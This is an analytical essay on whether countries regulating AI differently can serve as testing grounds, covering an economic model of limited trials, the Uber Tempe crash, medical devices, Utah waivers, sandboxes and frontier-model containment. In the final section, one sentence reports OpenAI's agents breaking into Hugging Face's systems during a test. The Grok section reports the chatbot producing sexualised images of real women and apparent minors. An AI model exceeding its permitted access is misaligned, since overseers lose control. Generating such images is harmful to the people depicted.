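In *The tradeoffs of AI regulation*, the economist Raghuram Rajan (2025) sees advantages for everyone when countries regulate AI differently. In his account, American chatbot companies experiment and grow quickly under light rules, then face Europe's stricter standards when they want to sell abroad. By then they have the money and the motive to find cheap ways of reducing the risks. They may later use the same methods at home, which would give the world more innovation and safer products.

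This argument holds even if both governments have the wrong policy. Rajan thinks the United States regulates too little and too late, and Europe too much and too soon, but each can learn from the other's mistakes as long as their policies differ.

The full essay, which Chicago Booth published as *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*, also explains why a small trial may be a poor substitute for a wide launch. A trial with a few hundred people cannot show how a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, or reveal uses that nobody planned.

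Rajan warns that American companies could cause global harm before European regulators catch up, and that Europe could keep discouraging innovation before it starts. Perhaps the greatest danger, in his view, is that one side forces its rules on the other, which would end the comparison. He also warns that an industry that grows without rules may become powerful enough to shape them, as crypto companies did. This last danger may be the most serious problem for his argument, because lessons from the experiment won't protect anyone if the companies that profited from it can block new rules.

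A government may also accept the risk without weighing it. Abiri argues that governments who see AI as a race say they support responsible AI but delay concrete limits because they fear falling behind. Their residents then become test subjects by default.

*Decolonial AI* (2020) criticizes companies that test software on people abroad because the other country lacks safeguards, or because the test would be illegal at home. Researchers call this "ethics dumping". The paper's main example is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which worked on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017. According to the paper, the company chose these countries partly for their weak data protection laws and intended to use the tools later in American and British elections.

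The dates support only part of this account. Nigeria's election could have been a rehearsal for the British referendum and the American presidential election of 2016, but Kenya's came after both. The paper raises another problem for Rajan's argument, which is that the company's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western democracies. If nobody abroad notices harm in the testing country, its residents suffer and others learn nothing from it.

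The people at risk may also be a disadvantaged group within a rich country. The paper's other examples include a child welfare algorithm in New Zealand that initially targeted Māori families, and policing software that Palantir tested in New Orleans without public approval.

### A model of trial and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows when a limited trial is better than an immediate launch or a ban. Its model has one developer, N households and two periods. Nobody knows at the start how much harm the product will do, and the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society.

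Releasing the product to everyone at once is good for society if:

u − i ≥ (N + χ) × e

Here u is the product's value to a user, i is the expected harm to that user, and e is the expected harm to each household from each additional user. χ is the developer's own exposure to e, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as a household's).

Suppose there are a million households, and each user gains $100 from a product, net of the expected harm to themselves. If each additional user costs every household 0.02 cents, the total harm is $200 per user, so society should not release the product to everyone yet. The developer counts at most 0.02 cents of that harm and would release the product.

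Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm, which works here if everyone agrees about the risk. But if the regulator charges for harm after it happens, and the developer thinks the harm will be only a quarter as large as society does, the developer expects a bill of $50 per user and still launches. Limited liability makes this worse, because a developer ignores damages it could never pay.

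The regulator could instead tax developers in advance for expected harm. That would discourage a full launch, but an optimistic developer expects good results from a trial and would run a larger one than is best for society. To correct for this, the regulator needs to know what the developer believes. The right tax is higher for optimists, so every developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

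Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users directly, in two stages. The regulator first decides between full release and a trial with a maximum number of users. After seeing the results, it either approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. In the model, this policy produces the best outcome for society, and the regulator needs only its own estimate of the risk.

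That result depends on several assumptions:

- **The regulator's estimate counts as correct.** If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy will keep good products off the market.
- **The developer can withdraw the product.** If it cannot, a trial has no value in the model, and the regulator must simply allow or forbid the release. Publishing a model's weights comes close to this case.
- **The product already exists.** In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how novel to make the product. The two-stage policy then no longer guaranteed the best outcome, because the developer might choose the wrong level of novelty.
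- **All households are alike.** The model therefore cannot say whether it is fair to run the trial on one group for the benefit of another.

Guerreiro and colleagues write that people often found it implausible that companies would limit a launch to learn about risks to society, and now point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a trial of this kind.

### Two countries that can wait for each other

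Guerreiro and colleagues model a single country. With two countries, each has a reason to wait for the other to allow a release first. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem.

In a hypothetical case, a pioneer and a neighbour of the same size would each gain $10 billion a year for two years from a new AI product. The product may have a hidden fault that would cost a country using it $40 billion a year. If either country uses the product in the first year, both learn whether it has the fault and can avoid the product in the second year if it does.

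Suppose the chance of a fault is 30%. In the first year, the pioneer expects to lose $2 billion (10 − 0.3 × 40). In the second, it uses the product only if there is no fault, which is worth $7 billion on average (0.7 × 10). The pioneer therefore expects to gain $5 billion over the two years. The neighbour skips the first year, so it expects to gain $7 billion.

If the chance of a fault is 45%, the country that goes first loses $8 billion on average in the first year, and each country gains $5.5 billion in the second. Neither country wants to go first, although together they would gain $3 billion if one did.

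| Expected value, in billions of dollars | Pioneer | Neighbour | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of a fault | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 45% chance of a fault | −2.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 45% chance, with half the harm falling on the neighbour | 6.5 | −3.5 | 3 |

If neither country goes first, both get nothing. At 30%, a country benefits from waiting as long as another goes first, but at 45%, every country waits too long. The neighbour could solve this by paying the pioneer $4 billion to go first, leaving each country with a gain of $1.5 billion.

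A smaller trial could also solve the problem. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the chance of learning something rises quickly with the first few users and then more slowly. Suppose this chance equals the share of the population in the trial raised to the power of 0.3. A trial on 10% of the pioneer's people then costs $0.8 billion and has a 50% chance of giving the answer (0.1^0.3 = 0.50). The trial is worth about $2 billion to the pioneer, so the pioneer no longer needs to be paid.

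A 10% trial is close to the best size for the pioneer alone. If the pioneer also counted the neighbour's benefit, the best size would be about 28%. A country that considers only itself therefore runs a smaller trial than would be best for the world. But the larger trial would put almost three times as many of the pioneer's residents at risk, mostly for the neighbour's benefit.

The last row of the table reverses the conflict. If half the harm falls on the neighbour, the pioneer expects to gain $1 billion in the first year (10 − 0.45 × 20) and goes ahead. The neighbour has an expected loss of $9 billion that year without using the product.

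Unlike a country, a developer choosing where to launch counts only the fines and damages it expects to pay, so it may go ahead even when both countries would prefer to wait.

### Self-driving cars in Arizona

In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. Uber argued that it did not need one because a human safety driver sat in every car. California then revoked the cars' registrations but offered to let Uber continue if it applied for a permit, as twenty other companies had done, according to The Drive.

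After California demanded a permit for its self-driving cars, Uber shut down its San Francisco tests and trucked the cars to Arizona the next day. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, promised them "open arms and wide open roads", as Somerville and Sage reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*.

The timing is strong but not conclusive evidence that light rules attracted the tests. *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reports that Uber already had a research partnership with the University of Arizona and declined to say whether California's action had prompted the move. Waymo, Google's sister company, was also testing in Arizona, so the state probably had other attractions.

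On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was neither a customer nor an employee, so she had never agreed to take part in a test. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the crash probably happened because the safety driver was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision.

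According to the NTSB's full report, Uber's self-driving division had no manager dedicated to the safety of its road tests. A few months before the crash, the division had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The driver's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The driver would have had a clear view of Herzberg for 5.6 seconds before the impact.

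The NTSB also found that Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing contributed to the fatal Uber crash, according to AZPM. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor. State officials told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies, IEEE Spectrum reported in *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. California required permit holders to report crashes and any time a driver had to take over. Similar reports in Arizona might have revealed a pattern, but a permit could not have ensured that the driver watched the road.

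Other places did learn from the crash. Uber stopped its road tests in every city the next day, a week before Arizona suspended them. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, each car carried two people, was limited to 25 miles per hour and ran software that allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 would have prevented the crash. Pittsburgh got a safer version because of a death in Tempe, which is how lessons are supposed to spread under the testing-ground argument.

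The lessons spread partly because a public agency investigated and published its findings. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crash concerned everyone testing automated cars, according to Transport Topics. The agency also asked for a review process before automated cars are tested on public roads, Heavy Duty Trucking reported in *NTSB Wants Tighter Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Tests* (2019). The United States has no equivalent investigator for frontier AI, and the incident reports that developers send to California, New York and Illinois are confidential.

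### Medical devices in Europe

Europe long regulated medical devices more lightly than the United States. A manufacturer could sell a high-risk device in Europe after a private certification body had checked its safety and performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally also wanted evidence that such a device worked in patients.

In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that the EU approved between 2005 and 2010. Of the 206 that the United States also approved, the EU approved 63% first, according to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*. The United States did not approve the other 103 during the study.

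Regulators or manufacturers issued a safety alert or recall for 27% of the devices approved first in the EU (62 of 232), compared with 14% of those approved first in the US (11 of 77). After adjusting for other differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues found that the EU-first group had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a wide margin of error from 1.4 to 6.2 times.

The difference may have arisen because Europe's checks missed faults that an American trial would have found, or because companies took their riskier designs to Europe first. Either explanation would fit the testing-ground argument. But an alert can concern a minor problem, and the study did not count injured patients. Europeans also benefited from the devices that worked, sometimes years before Americans could get them. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*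 (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found that Europe authorised new heart devices three to seven years before the United States.

Europe's lighter rules did not bring every kind of device sooner. OrthoBuzz (2016) reports that in Hwang and colleagues' data, the FDA approved orthopaedic devices faster than Europe did. Approval also did not guarantee use. Europe had accepted the risk of early approval, but one of the study's researchers told TCTMD, for *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that European doctors seemed to be waiting for the results of American trials before recommending some devices.

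Part of the problem was that Europe produced little public evidence. Companies published the main trial results for fewer than half of the devices that counted as major innovations. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* describes a certification body that refused to share clinical data because it considered them commercially sensitive. When results stay secret, residents of the testing ground bear the risk and nobody learns much. The EU has applied a stricter regulation since 2021.

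### Utah's waivers for AI products

Utah has tried a more controlled form of light regulation. A 2024 law created a state AI office that can agree with a company to relax particular rules for a limited time. The agreement can reduce fines or give the company time to correct a breach, and can require the company to compensate users.

The first agreement was with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health app for teenagers. The office also studied mental health chatbots more widely, and the state acted on what the office learned within about a year. In 2025 it passed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' health data.

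In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a New York company, to trial an AI system that renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Doctronic said it had taken out malpractice insurance for the system.

The waiver almost certainly attracted this product, because prescribing normally requires a licensed professional. Its errors are also much easier to contain than a self-driving car's, because a wrong renewal mainly endangers the patient who asked for it, and the company knows who that patient is. Other states will learn most if Utah publishes the system's error rate, including renewals it wrongly refused.

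However, Utah's agreements don't bring frontier models to the state sooner, because people there could already use ChatGPT and Claude on the same day as other Americans. The state relaxed rules on what a company may do with AI in a licensed profession, so its experience is better evidence about health regulation than about frontier release rules.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the totals are rough.

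This happened to people under both strict and light rules, so light rules do not explain where it occurred. X offered the feature in many countries at once, including the UK and EU members, which already had laws on harmful online content. The frontier laws would also have done little to prevent the harm. Such images are not a critical safety incident under the three American state laws. They are also not among the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code must assess, although the Code also tells developers to look for risks to fundamental rights.

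Governments responded quickly but unevenly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and the UK government said it would bring into force a law against creating such images. California's Attorney General began an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

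X first limited image generation to paying users. In mid-January, it said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, and would block users from generating such images where they are illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after X promised further safeguards.

Other countries learned within days, partly because anyone could see the images. The block on illegal images depends on the user's location rather than the victim's. If a man in a country where such images are legal makes one of a woman in London, British law may not stop him, and she can still suffer when people she knows see it. A strict country can therefore protect its residents much better from users at home than from users abroad.

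Indonesia and Malaysia also do not fully fit the account in *Decolonial AI*. They have less influence over technology companies than the United States or the EU, yet they were the first to block the product. A government can act quickly against a product that runs on the company's servers if it is willing to lose access.

### What regulatory sandboxes have shown

A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies test a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. It is the closest existing policy to the trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one, for financial technology, in 2015. By 2023, there were about 100 sandbox initiatives worldwide.

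Sandboxes seem to help the companies in them. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* cites a 2024 study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which found that British sandbox companies raised more capital and produced more patents. The regulator may have reduced uncertainty for investors, or investors may have treated selection as an endorsement.

These studies do not show whether customers were better off, which is an important gap in the testing-ground argument because the public benefit is supposed to justify the public risk. Allen argues that regulators may learn less than they hope, because the companies that apply are not typical and confidentiality can stop regulators from sharing what they find. A regulator that helps a company succeed may also become too sympathetic to it.

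In 2020, an international network of financial regulators invited companies to test products in several countries. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and the network has not run a second round. Each company had to meet every participating country's conditions rather than a single common set.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave each member state until August 2026 to set up an AI sandbox or join another country's. These sandboxes are mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, explains that they cannot relax legal rules, and that completing a trial does not create a presumption that the product complies with the Act. Companies get advice but remain liable for harm to other people.

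This protects residents better than Utah's approach, but companies have less reason to take part. Ahern also warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose the member state that interprets the Act most leniently in its sandbox. A country could then compete for trials without changing the law.

### Why a frontier model is hard to contain

A testing ground works best when any harm stays where the product is used, appears quickly and stops when the company withdraws the product. Utah's prescription trial comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a frontier model may meet none of them.

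A model used in one country can harm people in another. A criminal can use a model in a lenient country to attack a hospital in a strict one, and a pathogen would spread regardless of either country's AI law. Harm can also begin before any country has allowed a launch, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

A small trial is also likely to miss rare misuse. Suppose one user in a million would use a model to cause a disaster. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a launch to 100 million users would include about 100. Ordinary use reveals common faults, such as wrong medical advice, but developers need red-teaming to find rare and severe ones. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming but leave it out of their model for simplicity.

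The economist Joshua Gans (2024) recommends running more small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and making AI adoption easier to reverse. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, such as Fable, but it cannot recall published weights. Allowing publication in one country therefore permanently exposes every other country to the model.

In practice, few countries can wait while another goes first, since by early 2026 GovAI's data no longer included late public releases in the EU or the UK. Countries that get a model on the same day take the same risk and can't learn from each other beforehand.

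Limiting a trial to certain users, as trusted access does, may therefore be more useful than limiting it to one country. Trusted access can include organisations in many countries, but it works only while the developer keeps control of the model.

In the numerical example with cross-border harm, the neighbour loses $3.5 billion because of a launch it did not allow. Its own stricter release rules would not recover any of that money. The neighbour would need an agreement with the pioneer, or a way to make the developer pay for harm in both countries. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider international cooperation essential when AI systems cause harm across borders.
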